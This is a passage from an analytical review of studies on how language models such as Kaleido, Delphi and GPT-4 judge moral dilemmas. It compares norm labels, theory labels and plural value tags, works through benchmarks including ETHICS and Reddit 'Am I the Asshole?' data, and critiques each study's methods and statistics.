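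Offensive posts may also be hard because the considerations Kaleido gives describe the argument over offensive speech but don't show where the workers drew the line. When the researchers ran Kaleido on the corpus these posts come from, the considerations it most often gave in their favour included freedom of speech, humour and honesty, while those it most often gave against them included respect, equality and tolerance.

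Delphi scored higher on all four sources, by 8 to 30 points before recalibration and by 8 to 15 points after it. But Delphi had trained on Norm Bank judgments like the ones in the test, whereas Kaleido had trained on GPT-4's considerations and never on a verdict, so the scores don't show that norm labels capture moral thinking better. Training on the bank matters a great deal. When Jiang and colleagues tested GPT-3, a much larger model without that training, it matched 60.2% of the labels, against Delphi's 92.8%.

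The test also used norm labels as the right answers. Matching them requires information about how these particular workers weighed the considerations and where they drew the line between "discretionary" and "negative". Delphi could learn both from the training data. A system that listed every consideration correctly would still have to guess the label, and the test gave no credit for identifying a case as contested.

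A win for Kaleido would have been ambiguous too. Kaleido assigns each valence with the whole description as input, so an overall verdict on the act could influence every valence. For "Stealing candy from a baby", it lists happiness as opposing the theft, even though its explanation includes the possibility that the thief will be happier for a while. If this happens often, the tags are derived from a verdict rather than used to reach one.

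### Theory labels and single tags

Sorensen and colleagues also compared Kaleido with the 2023 version of ChatGPT on the five parts of ETHICS. They gave ChatGPT a few worked examples first but gave Kaleido none.

| Part | Kaleido | ChatGPT | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | 17.5 | 17.6 | 6.3 |
| Deontology | 19.8 | 20.6 | 6.3 |
| Virtue | 33.1 | 24.9 | 8.2 |
| Utilitarianism | 76.5 | 59.4 | 50.0 |
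| Commonsense | 71.5 | 80.3 | 50.0 |
| Average | 43.7 | 40.6 | 24.2 |

The scores for justice and deontology look very low because a model earns credit only if it gets every item in a group of related items right. With four items in a group, guessing succeeds one time in 16. Kaleido's 17.5% for justice would correspond to getting about 65% of single items right if its errors were independent.

Kaleido's lead in the average comes from the utilitarian part. Without it, ChatGPT would lead 35.9 to 35.5. On the harder test items, Kaleido averaged 36.4 and ChatGPT 34.6.

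These results provide little evidence about combining several considerations, because the researchers chose a single consideration for each of the four theory-based parts. For justice, they used Kaleido's valence for "fairness". For deontology, they used its valence for a "duty to have a valid reason", applied to the act of giving the excuse. For virtue, they asked whether the trait was relevant to the scenario, and for utilitarianism, they asked whether pleasure supported or opposed claims that one scenario was more pleasurable than the other. Kaleido had not trained on ETHICS, but the researchers tried up to ten wordings for each part and kept the one that did best on 1,000 labelled ETHICS training items.

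The results show that a model trained on plural tags can answer questions framed in terms of a moral theory. We would expect this if ETHICS mostly labels kinds of moral consideration, as the criticism of its structure suggests.

Models released since then do much better on the commonsense items and the Norm Bank. In tests by Alizadeh and colleagues, the base version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters scored about 75% on the Norm Bank sample without examples, and the chat version scored about eight points higher. Searching for coherent labels raised the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from 67% to 96% on the commonsense items. The utilitarian part remained the hardest, with 82% for the large Llama model and 60% for Mistral. These figures aren't comparable with Kaleido's because the tests' true-or-false format removes the neutral class and the group scoring. The models were also open-weight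 systems from around 2024, so the results don't show how the strongest models of 2026 would do.

### Conflict between tags as a sign of disagreement

Even if the tags can't determine a verdict, a conflict between them might show where people's verdicts will differ. Sorensen and colleagues measured this conflict by the entropy of Kaleido's three shares:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where *p* is the share for "supports", "opposes" or "either". *H* is 0 when one share is 100% and reaches its maximum of about 1.58 when all three are equal. The lie to the friend, with shares of 34%, 55% and 11%, has an entropy of 1.35. An act with shares of 90%, 5% and 5% has an entropy of 0.57. Removing honesty from the lie reverses the verdict but raises the entropy only to 1.41, so this measure depends less on getting the weights exactly right.

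The researchers tested entropy on MoralChoice and Social Chemistry. MoralChoice, a 2023 collection of moral scenarios, has 687 scenarios with low ambiguity and 680 with high ambiguity. For Social Chemistry, the researchers counted a judgment as uncontroversial if workers estimated that at least 99% of people would agree with it, and as controversial if the estimate was below 50%. In both datasets, cases with higher entropy were more likely to be ambiguous or controversial, although Kaleido had not been trained to predict either.

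This is the most direct evidence in the paper that plural tags carry information about disagreement, but the test was fairly easy. It left out the Social Chemistry judgments between the two extremes, where a useful measure would have to make finer distinctions. Social Chemistry's estimates are also workers' guesses about what other people think, not counts of actual judgments. A worker who assumes everyone shares their view could mark a divisive act as uncontroversial.

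The researchers separated the two classes using the entropy threshold that gave the highest F1. They don't describe choosing it on one set of cases and testing it on another, so the separation may look somewhat better than it would on new cases. A high F1 is also easy to get when the classes are about equal in size; for example, calling every MoralChoice scenario ambiguous would score 0.66. Entropy still tends to be higher in ambiguous cases, regardless of the threshold.

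Entropy is also misleading for the "either" valence. If Kaleido labelled every consideration "either" with full confidence, the entropy would be 0, the same as if it had labelled them all "opposes". Yet people who fill in the missing details differently may well disagree. An even split between "supports" and "opposes" has an entropy of only 1, less than that of the lie to the friend. A measure that treated conflict and missing details separately would be easier to interpret.

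### Prompting models with theories and values

Researchers can also compare kinds of consideration without training on tags, by telling a language model what to think about before it judges. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023) did this with GPT-4 and a small Llama 2 model in *Rethinking Machine Ethics*. Each prompt asked for a short analysis based on one theory, followed by a verdict. The theories were justice, deontology and utilitarianism, which came from ETHICS, and the theory of dyadic morality, which explains moral judgment in terms of perceived harm.

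The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on three parts of ETHICS. These figures are much higher than those for Kaleido and ChatGPT because Zhou and colleagues scored single items.

| Theory in the prompt | Justice | Deontology | Utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0 | 59.0 | 64.5 |
| Justice | 81.5 | 77.0 | 73.0 |
| Deontology | 77.0 | 88.5 | 71.5 |
| Utilitarianism | 75.0 | 71.5 | 82.0 |
| Dyadic morality | 70.5 | 72.5 | 74.9 |

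Each theory's prompt worked best on its own part of ETHICS, which suggests that GPT-4 can follow instructions to apply a theory. But the prompts also came close to describing how the workers had labelled the data. The question in the utilitarian prompt, for instance, was how pleasant the result would be for the person in the scenario, which is nearly what the workers had been asked. The prompts may have helped as much by clarifying the question as by getting GPT-4 to reason with the theory. On the deontology part, even prompts with the wrong theories raised accuracy by more than 12 points, so part of the gain didn't depend on which theory the prompt named.

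Zhou and colleagues then used the same theories to predict norm labels in the commonsense part of ETHICS and in Social Chemistry. This is the closest existing test of which considerations predict ordinary people's verdicts. Dyadic morality, a psychological theory of how people judge, was the most accurate, at up to 86.8%, ahead of three philosophical theories of how people should judge.

The result supports the harm theory less than it seems to, because GPT-4 was prompted to consider whether the act violated a norm, then who might feel negative emotions, and only then who might suffer harm. The first question covers roughly what a norm label records. One version of the prompt also included an instruction to consider the norms of English-speaking communities, where the annotators came from. The prompt might have worked as well without the harm question, and testing it with each question removed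 in turn would show which one mattered.

Zhou and colleagues attributed the largest share of disagreements between GPT-4 and the labels to problems in the datasets, mainly inadequate annotation and missing context. They discussed moral foundations theory as background but didn't include it among the prompts, so their study can't show whether several foundations predict verdicts better than harm alone.

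In *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models*, Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens (2025) paired each of four value systems, including moral foundations theory and Schwartz's values, with each of eight ethical theories, and tested all 32 pairs on two models. Schwartz's values with care ethics, which emphasises empathy and the duties that come with relationships, scored highest at 62.7%. Moral foundations with deontology scored 62.3%, a negligible difference given how much both scores varied.

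The researchers then tested the winning pair on 12 open models with 3 to 123 billion parameters. They compared it with asking the model for a verdict only, for free reasoning before the verdict, and for reasoning from first principles. The table averages the published accuracies over the 12 models.

| Test | Verdict only | Free reasoning | Schwartz and care ethics | First principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
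| ValuePrism, valence | 68.5 | 72.4 | 73.0 | 73.8 |
| UniMoral | 63.8 | 65.7 | 67.0 | 69.3 |
| MoralCoT | 58.3 | 61.6 | 63.1 | 67.2 |
| ETHICS, hard deontology items | 59.1 | 63.5 | 61.4 | 67.7 |

UniMoral contains moral scenarios with people's judgments, and MoralCoT contains 148 short cases about matters such as jumping a queue. The ValuePrism test involves tagging a given value as supporting or opposing an act, and each answer is scored against GPT-4's. That answer is a tag, although Chakraborty and colleagues treat it as a moral decision, so only the other three tests concern verdicts.

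Naming values and a theory in the prompt helped little more than asking the model to reason freely. In the researchers' analysis, which controls for model and dataset, the values prompt gained 3.7 points over asking for only a verdict, and free reasoning gained 3.6. The values prompt should have had an advantage, because the researchers had picked it as the best of 32 pairs of values and theory using the same four datasets. A prompt for first-principles reasoning, which listed no values, gained 7.3 points.

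Chakraborty and colleagues never tested a value system or an ethical theory on its own, so their results can't show which of the two helped. They argue, perhaps rightly, that values alone would be too abstract to guide a model and theories alone too rigid. On the deontology items, the values prompt did worse than free reasoning, possibly because care ethics drew attention to feelings and relationships when the question was whether an excuse was reasonable.

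Small differences between prompts also call for caution because the form of a question can change the answer. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) kept the moral conflict the same while varying how the story was told and how four models had to respond. Superficial changes had little effect, but changing the point of view often changed the verdict, and changing the task format could too. A prompt that names Schwartz's values differs from one that asks for free reasoning in length and structure as well as moral content.

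### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have compared how well theory labels, norm labels and plural tags predict the same human verdicts under otherwise equal conditions. Delphi and Kaleido differ in size, training data and task. The prompting studies keep the model the same but compare instructions rather than labels attached to cases.

Researchers could test whether tags improve predictions by asking a new group of people to judge a set of situations and keeping every person's answer. They would then train copies of one model to predict those answers, one from the situation alone and the others from the situation plus one kind of label. The version without labels is essential because a capable model may already infer from "telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings" that honesty and kindness conflict. Tags would then add nothing to its predictions, even if they described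 people's thinking perfectly. Scoring the predicted split of opinion as well as the majority verdict would test whether the tags help predict disagreement, which a single verdict hides.

The labels would also need to contain comparable information. The rule "It's wrong to lie to your friends" includes a judgment, which a model could copy to predict the verdict without weighing anything, whereas the tag "honesty, opposes" says only that one value counts against the action. Social Chemistry's rules have both judgments and moral foundation tags, but they don't provide a ready-made test because workers tagged the rules they had written, not the situations. The tags therefore reflect which considerations each worker chose to put into words.

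## The reasons people and language models give for real dilemmas

In most of the studies so far, people chose from a preset list of considerations. Rationales, the reasons people give in their own words, are a more direct record of what they think matters in a case. The Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?" has millions of them. People describe a conflict from their own lives, and strangers reply with a verdict and usually an explanation.

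*SCRUPLES* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2021), an early dataset from this forum, contains 32,766 anecdotes with 626,714 judgments of who was in the wrong, but not the reasons for those judgments. In one anecdote, the writer shuts the door on an insurance salesman before he can speak, and all seven readers side with the writer. They may have objected to the intrusion or approved of an honest refusal that saved everyone's time.

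### Comparing people's reasons with models' reasons

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) kept both the verdicts and the reasons. They started with 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024. Because language models have trained on this forum and might repeat memorised verdicts, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini retell each post in neutral language. They then asked the same model three times whether the retelling came from the forum, and kept only the 7.2% of posts that it never identified as coming from there. The resulting Moral Dilemma Dataset has 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human judgments, an average of 32 per dilemma. In one dilemma, a restaurant supervisor formally disciplines her 16-year-old sister for breaking a rule the girl didn't know about.

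The researchers asked ten language models for a verdict and a rationale, prompting each model as many times per dilemma as there were human judgments. For each dilemma, they measured the gap

Δ = |*P*(human) − *P*(model)|

where *P* is the share of answers that call the behaviour acceptable. If 60% of commenters and 95% of a model's answers do so, the gap is 35 points.

The average gap was about 24 points for the OpenAI models and 22 for a panel that combined all the models. Gaps were small when commenters agreed with each other. On the most evenly split dilemmas, they rose to about 34 points for the OpenAI models and 30 for the panel, because the models often gave the same answer nearly every time, usually "acceptable". Prompting them to answer as Reddit users of various ages and genders didn't help.

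To compare the reasons, Russo and colleagues applied Kaleido, the model trained on ValuePrism, to every rationale and kept only the values it produced. This gave 3,783 different expressions, some as specific as "emotional well-being of Michael". They grouped expressions with similar embeddings and had a language model name the groups. Five people then revised the result into a list of 60 values.

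| Value | Share of people's mentions | Share of models' mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 5.5% | 22.3% |
| Care | 3.9% | 12.7% |
| Well-being | 2.2% | 10.9% |
| Respect | 4.2% | 7.8% |
| Compassion | 4.5% | 6.6% |
| Honesty | 3.5% | 4.7% |
| Ten commonest values in each group | 35.2% | 81.6% |

Nine of the ten most common values are the same for people and models, but the models use them far more often. People's values were also more varied within each dilemma. Entropy, scaled to run from 0 to 1, averaged 0.57 for people and 0.46 for models.

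### Which findings survive the method

The finding about verdicts is the more secure of the two because it doesn't depend on Kaleido or on the list of values. However, the commenters had read the original posts, while the models were given only the retellings. One retelling refers to a husband's "verbal abuse", which makes it fairly clear who is at fault. If other retellings are slanted too, a case that divided the commenters could have been clear-cut in the version the models were given. Asking new people to judge the retellings would show how much of the gap comes from the rewriting.

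The filter also kept the posts that looked least like the rest of the forum, so the results may not hold for the other 93%, let alone for moral disagreements in general. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones might do better.

The finding about values is less secure. Kaleido was trained on GPT-4's lists, so its vocabulary probably suits the way models write. A model's rationale is usually a tidy explanation in general terms, whereas a Reddit comment may be a joke, an insult or a personal story from which Kaleido has to infer the value. If the inferred values are scattered, people's reasons will look more varied than they are. Russo and colleagues rely on earlier human ratings of Kaleido, but those raters judged considerations for short descriptions of acts, not values extracted from comments. Hand-coding a sample of both kinds of rationale would be a better check.

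The groups of values are also poorly separated. The silhouette score compares an expression's average distance *a* from the rest of its own group with its average distance *b* from the nearest other group:

*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

The best grouping scored 0.09, where a score near 1 means that the groups are distinct and a score near 0 means that expressions lie on the border between groups. Four of the five reviewers proposed the same final list, which is reassuring, but it still has separate entries for care, compassion, consideration, thoughtfulness and sensitivity. Merging some of these would change both the 35.2% and 81.6% figures. But the same list applies to people and models, so poor grouping alone probably couldn't create such a large difference between them.

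The weakest claims are about which particular values models neglect. The researchers report that people mention inclusivity 41% more than models do, the largest excess for any value. Yet values outside the models' top ten make up about 65% of people's mentions and 18% of the models', so at least one of those values must have a share of people's mentions more than three times its share of the models'. These figures are compatible only if the 41% compares raw counts and the models' rationales contained many more mentions overall. Also, four of the ten values that the researchers call underrepresented in models, including prosperity, don't appear in the published list of values.

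Another difficulty is that each set of human rationales comes from a crowd. Thirty-two commenters can mention many values between them even if each one always mentions the same two or three, so the result doesn't show that an individual considers more values than a model does. It does suggest that a model's repeated answers are a poor substitute for a crowd's, though the size of the difference is uncertain.

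### What everyday dilemmas are about

Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues (2025), in *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas*, built their categories from posts on the same forum rather than extracting values with an existing model. Three of the researchers read several hundred posts and drew up 29 types of dilemma. Then 1,227 online participants labelled 5,090 posts with as many types as fitted, and a language model trained on their answers labelled all 369,161 posts. Participants chose an average of 2.8 types per post, so everyday dilemmas seldom fit a single category.

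| Type of dilemma | What the person may have done | Share of posts |
|---|---|---|
| Relational transgression | Something the other person in a relationship disapproves of | 44.2% |
| Behavioural overreaction | Reacted too strongly | 35.7% |
| Relational omission | Failed to do what the other person wants or expects | 24.0% |
| Unintended harm | Hurt or offended someone by accident | 22.9% |
| Rudeness | Been impolite | 21.2% |
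| Revelation | Hurt someone by telling the truth | 14.3% |
| Private feeling | Had an inappropriate emotion that others don't know about | 12.7% |
| Broken promise | Gone back on a commitment | 9.0% |

Obligations within relationships are the most common concern. Yudkin and colleagues argue that these obligations differ from the loyalty foundation. For example, one poster asks whether it was wrong not to hang up other people's clothes after taking them out of the washing machine. The question is about what people owe those they live with, not about betraying a group.

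"Relational transgression" is frequent partly because it is defined so broadly that it fits almost any family argument in which someone disapproves of what another person did. It is also a type of conflict rather than a consideration. Someone who skips a sister's wedding might mention the cost, a previous promise or years of bad treatment, and the type would be the same in each case. The 29 types therefore show where moral questions arise, but they can't replace plural tags.

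The pattern was similar outside Reddit. Yudkin and colleagues asked 510 people, chosen to resemble the US population, to describe an experience that made them worry about having been in the wrong. The frequencies of the 29 types correlated at 0.73 with those on the forum. Unintended harm was the most common type this time, but three of the four most common types in both samples concerned relationships. Both samples are mostly or entirely American, and the researchers expect relational obligations to matter even more in collectivist societies.

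They also tested whether moral foundations capture the same information. Dilemmas about how to share things correlated with the fairness foundation at 0.29, but lying, private feelings and two of the relational types had no correlation above 0.1 with any foundation. This test is weak because the researchers detected foundations with a list of moral words, and Nguyen and colleagues found that such lists are sometimes barely better than chance. In posts about family and marriage on the same forum, four of the five foundations were prominent when measured with a word list, but only loyalty was when measured with their trained classifier. A better measure might therefore link relational dilemmas to loyalty. But the classifier was trained on labels from annotators who had to fit every concern into the foundations, so the link could also mean that they applied the loyalty label to obligations it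 doesn't describe well.

Honesty is a clearer omission, because it has no foundation of its own even though dishonesty is one of the most harshly judged types of everyday behaviour. Commenters condemned cheating in 45% of cases and deliberate dishonesty in 43%, compared with 39% for intentional harm. The comparison doesn't show that people think lying is worse than hurting someone, because people who have done serious harm are unlikely to ask the forum whether they were wrong.

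ValuePrism includes honesty and family duties, but not the history of a relationship. Whether someone owes his mother money may depend on years of earlier favours, which don't fit in a one-line situation. ValuePrism probably also misses many questions about private feelings, because Sorensen and colleagues removed entries that weren't actions. Russo and colleagues lost more information about relationships by keeping only Kaleido's values and dropping its duties, which better describe what relatives owe each other.

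Over 80% of the posts involve an identifiable relationship. The care scenarios in the Moral Foundations Vignettes involve strangers, so they leave out the relationships that people's real dilemmas are most often about.

### The same verdict on different grounds

People who reach different verdicts on a dilemma may also give different reasons. In one post that Nguyen and colleagues analysed, a Catholic invites his atheist friends to his wedding party but not to the ceremony. Commenters who defended him were more likely to express care, arguing that he was trying to spare his friends a long service. Those who blamed him were more likely to express fairness, arguing that he should have given every guest the choice. They also expressed authority and purity more often, though words about religion may have influenced the classifier.

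People can also agree on a verdict for different reasons. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, using 500 short scenarios from ETHICS, 100 from each part. They chose items that seemed to need moral judgment rather than factual knowledge. Three people, drawn from a pool of five, gave a verdict and a reason for each scenario, and so did seven language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2.

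For commonsense cases they judged to be wrong, the annotators chose one or more of ten principles. The list follows Ross's duties but separates truthfulness from promise-keeping and adds freedom and respectfulness. For deontology cases, they also said whether an excuse was impossible, irrelevant, morally right or morally wrong. For justice cases, the main options concerned whether the treatment was deserved and whether it was partial. For the other two parts, the annotators gave only free-text reasons, which the researchers have not yet analysed.

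The three leading models matched the majority human verdict on 88% to 89% of items. Machidon and colleagues report how similar the chosen reasons were, but they don't give a single rate for how often people and models reached the same verdict for different reasons. The figures below for principles are Jaccard scores, which equal 1 when both annotators chose the same principles. The other two rows show how often the choices were identical.

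| Reason | Two people | Two leading models | A person and a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, commonsense cases | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Principles, deontology cases | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Status of the excuse | 63% | 77% | 54% |
| Justice reason | 73% | 76% | 65% |

The leading models resemble each other much more than people do. A person and a model have only somewhat less in common than two people do, so much of their mismatch would remain if another person replaced the model.

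The models' choices lean in a consistent direction, which is the stronger evidence for a difference. People most often called excuses irrelevant (38%), while the leading models most often called them morally wrong (57%). For these cases, people chose promise-keeping more than any other principle (27%), but models chose it much less often. In commonsense cases, the leading models chose respectfulness more often than people did (26% against 18%) and harm less often (35% against 41%).

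In one scenario, someone who is supposed to pay at a toll booth says, "No because I stole this car." All the annotators and models reject the excuse, but two of the three annotators call it irrelevant to the toll, while every model calls it morally wrong. Both descriptions seem fair, and the form allowed only one. The difference is clearer when a dog owner won't walk his dog because he walked it yesterday. The annotators call this excuse irrelevant, but several models call it morally wrong, which seems too severe. There were only five annotators, all from a similar Central European background, so some of these differences could reflect their habits rather than a general difference between people and models.

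A dataset of verdicts couldn't have shown any of this, because people can give the same verdict for different reasons. Suppose two people condemn the lie to the friend about his speech. One objects to the dishonesty, and the other fears that he will give the same dull speech at a job interview, but the dataset records identical verdicts. If the friend were about to retire and would never give another speech, only the first objection would remain, and the two people would disagree. Researchers couldn't predict that disagreement from the original labels, and they could infer the difference in reasons from verdicts alone only if the same people judged many versions of the case.

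### Steering models with several values

Russo and colleagues tried to bring models closer to people with a method they call Dynamic Moral Profiling. They counted how often human rationales mention each value, both overall and within each topic. They used these frequencies to generate random profiles, each a set of weighted values. They drew the topic frequencies from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces sets of shares that vary around an average. For each answer, they put a different profile in the prompt and told the model to base its judgment entirely on that profile.

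The average gap in verdicts fell from 22 points to 8, a reported improvement of 64.3%. On the most evenly split dilemmas, it fell from 31 points to 5. Value diversity, measured by entropy, rose by 13.1%, from 0.46 to 0.52, and the ten most common values' share of the models' mentions fell from 81.6% to 51.3%.

The five-point gap is suspiciously small. If people were evenly split and a model gave 32 random answers, each with a 50% chance of being "acceptable", its share of "acceptable" answers would still miss 50% by about seven points on average. A gap of five would be plausible if the most contested dilemmas had about 64 judgments each, rather than 32, but the paper doesn't report this.

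The test also lacks an important comparison with profiles that use random weights, which might have worked nearly as well as those based on human reasons. Without profiles, the models tended to give the same answer every time, so anything that made their answers vary could narrow the gap on split dilemmas. The rise in value diversity is even less surprising, because the prompt specifies which values to use. The researchers also calculated the profiles from the rationales in the dataset and don't mention setting any dilemmas aside for testing. This probably matters less, since a topic's typical values don't reveal the verdict on a particular dilemma.

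Russo and colleagues repeated the procedure with six moral foundations in place of the 60 values and found no improvement over the original models. They conclude that the foundations are too broad to guide a model well. This is some evidence that detailed tags steer models better than broad ones, but the foundations were at a disadvantage because one version of the test relied on a word list and the other had GPT-4 assign every value to a foundation, even values like punctuality and curiosity. A list of values can also be useful for steering without matching the categories people think in.

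Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, tried to control both which values a model expresses and how strongly. They tested ten models on 32 values drawn from Schwartz's theory, moral foundations, lists of rights and Ross's duties. Prompts told a model to value or reject something, either slightly or strongly. Another model then scored the response by ranking it against reference texts of known intensity, because direct ratings were unreliable. In 48% of cases, different models' direct ratings of the same text disagreed on whether it supported or opposed the value. Ranking reduced this to 29%.

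Models such as Grok-4 and Gemma 3 changed a lot when prompted, while Phi-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet changed little, especially when told to reject values such as benevolence. The models combined similar values roughly as expected, but when given opposed values, they tended to express one at the expense of the other. When a prompt set five values at different strengths, the strongest dominated, and values the model was told to reject usually weakened instead of reversing. A model given a long list of weights may therefore not follow them as written, which could also be a problem for Dynamic Moral Profiling.

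Kim and colleagues also built value profiles for 22 demographic groups from a small part of a dataset of American survey answers, then used them to predict each group's most common answer to other questions. Across three models, average accuracy rose from 51–57% with prompts that named only the group to 56–59% with the profiles. This is a modest improvement in predicting opinions, and the researchers didn't compare the models' reasons with the groups'.

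A model can mention the same values as people without reasoning as they do. In a post about a dispute between sisters, one commenter might mention autonomy to defend the poster and another might mention it to defend her sister. A model could mention autonomy as often as people do but always to defend the same sister, and a count of values would not detect the difference. The model could also reach its verdict first and add values that fit it afterwards.

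### Reasons that come after the judgment

The prompt that Russo and colleagues used makes this a real possibility, because it asks for the verdict before the rationale. Unless a model reasons before it starts to answer, as some do, the rationale can't have influenced the verdict. Commenters also often write their verdict first, but they may have thought of their reasons before writing it.

Jonathan Haidt argued in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001) that people usually judge by quick intuition and look for reasons afterwards. Part of his evidence came from interviews about acts such as consensual incest between adult siblings, which was described in a story written to rule out harm. Many participants kept their verdict even after giving up every reason they had offered. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) replied in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark* that participants often didn't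 believe the act was harmless, so they may have had a sincere reason that the interviewer refused to accept.

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012), people filled in a paper survey on moral questions, and a trick with the paper then reversed the meaning of two of their answers. When asked to discuss their answers, 69% failed to notice at least one of the changes. Participants often argued coherently for the opposite of what they had first said, so those arguments can't have been the reasons for their original answers.

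Stated reasons are sometimes accurate, however. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) studied three principles that affect how people judge harm. When participants explained their judgments, they generally mentioned the principles that causing harm is worse than allowing it and that harm through physical contact is worse than harm without it. They seldom mentioned the third, that harm used as a means is worse than harm as a side effect, although it also influenced their judgments. Rationales may therefore record some considerations accurately and omit others that people use without noticing.

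These experiments used invented cases and survey questions. People on Reddit choose which dilemmas to discuss, and they write for an audience, so they may give the reasons most likely to persuade others. Machidon and colleagues therefore treat rationales as the reasons people and models express, not as a record of how they reached a verdict.

A stronger test would be to change a fact that the reason depends on. Suppose a commenter blames the supervisor because her sister didn't know the rule. Researchers could ask the same commenter about a version in which the sister had been warned twice. If the commenter gave the same verdict for a different reason, the original reason probably didn't lead to the verdict. The same test would work on a language model, but neither Russo and colleagues nor Machidon and colleagues tried it.
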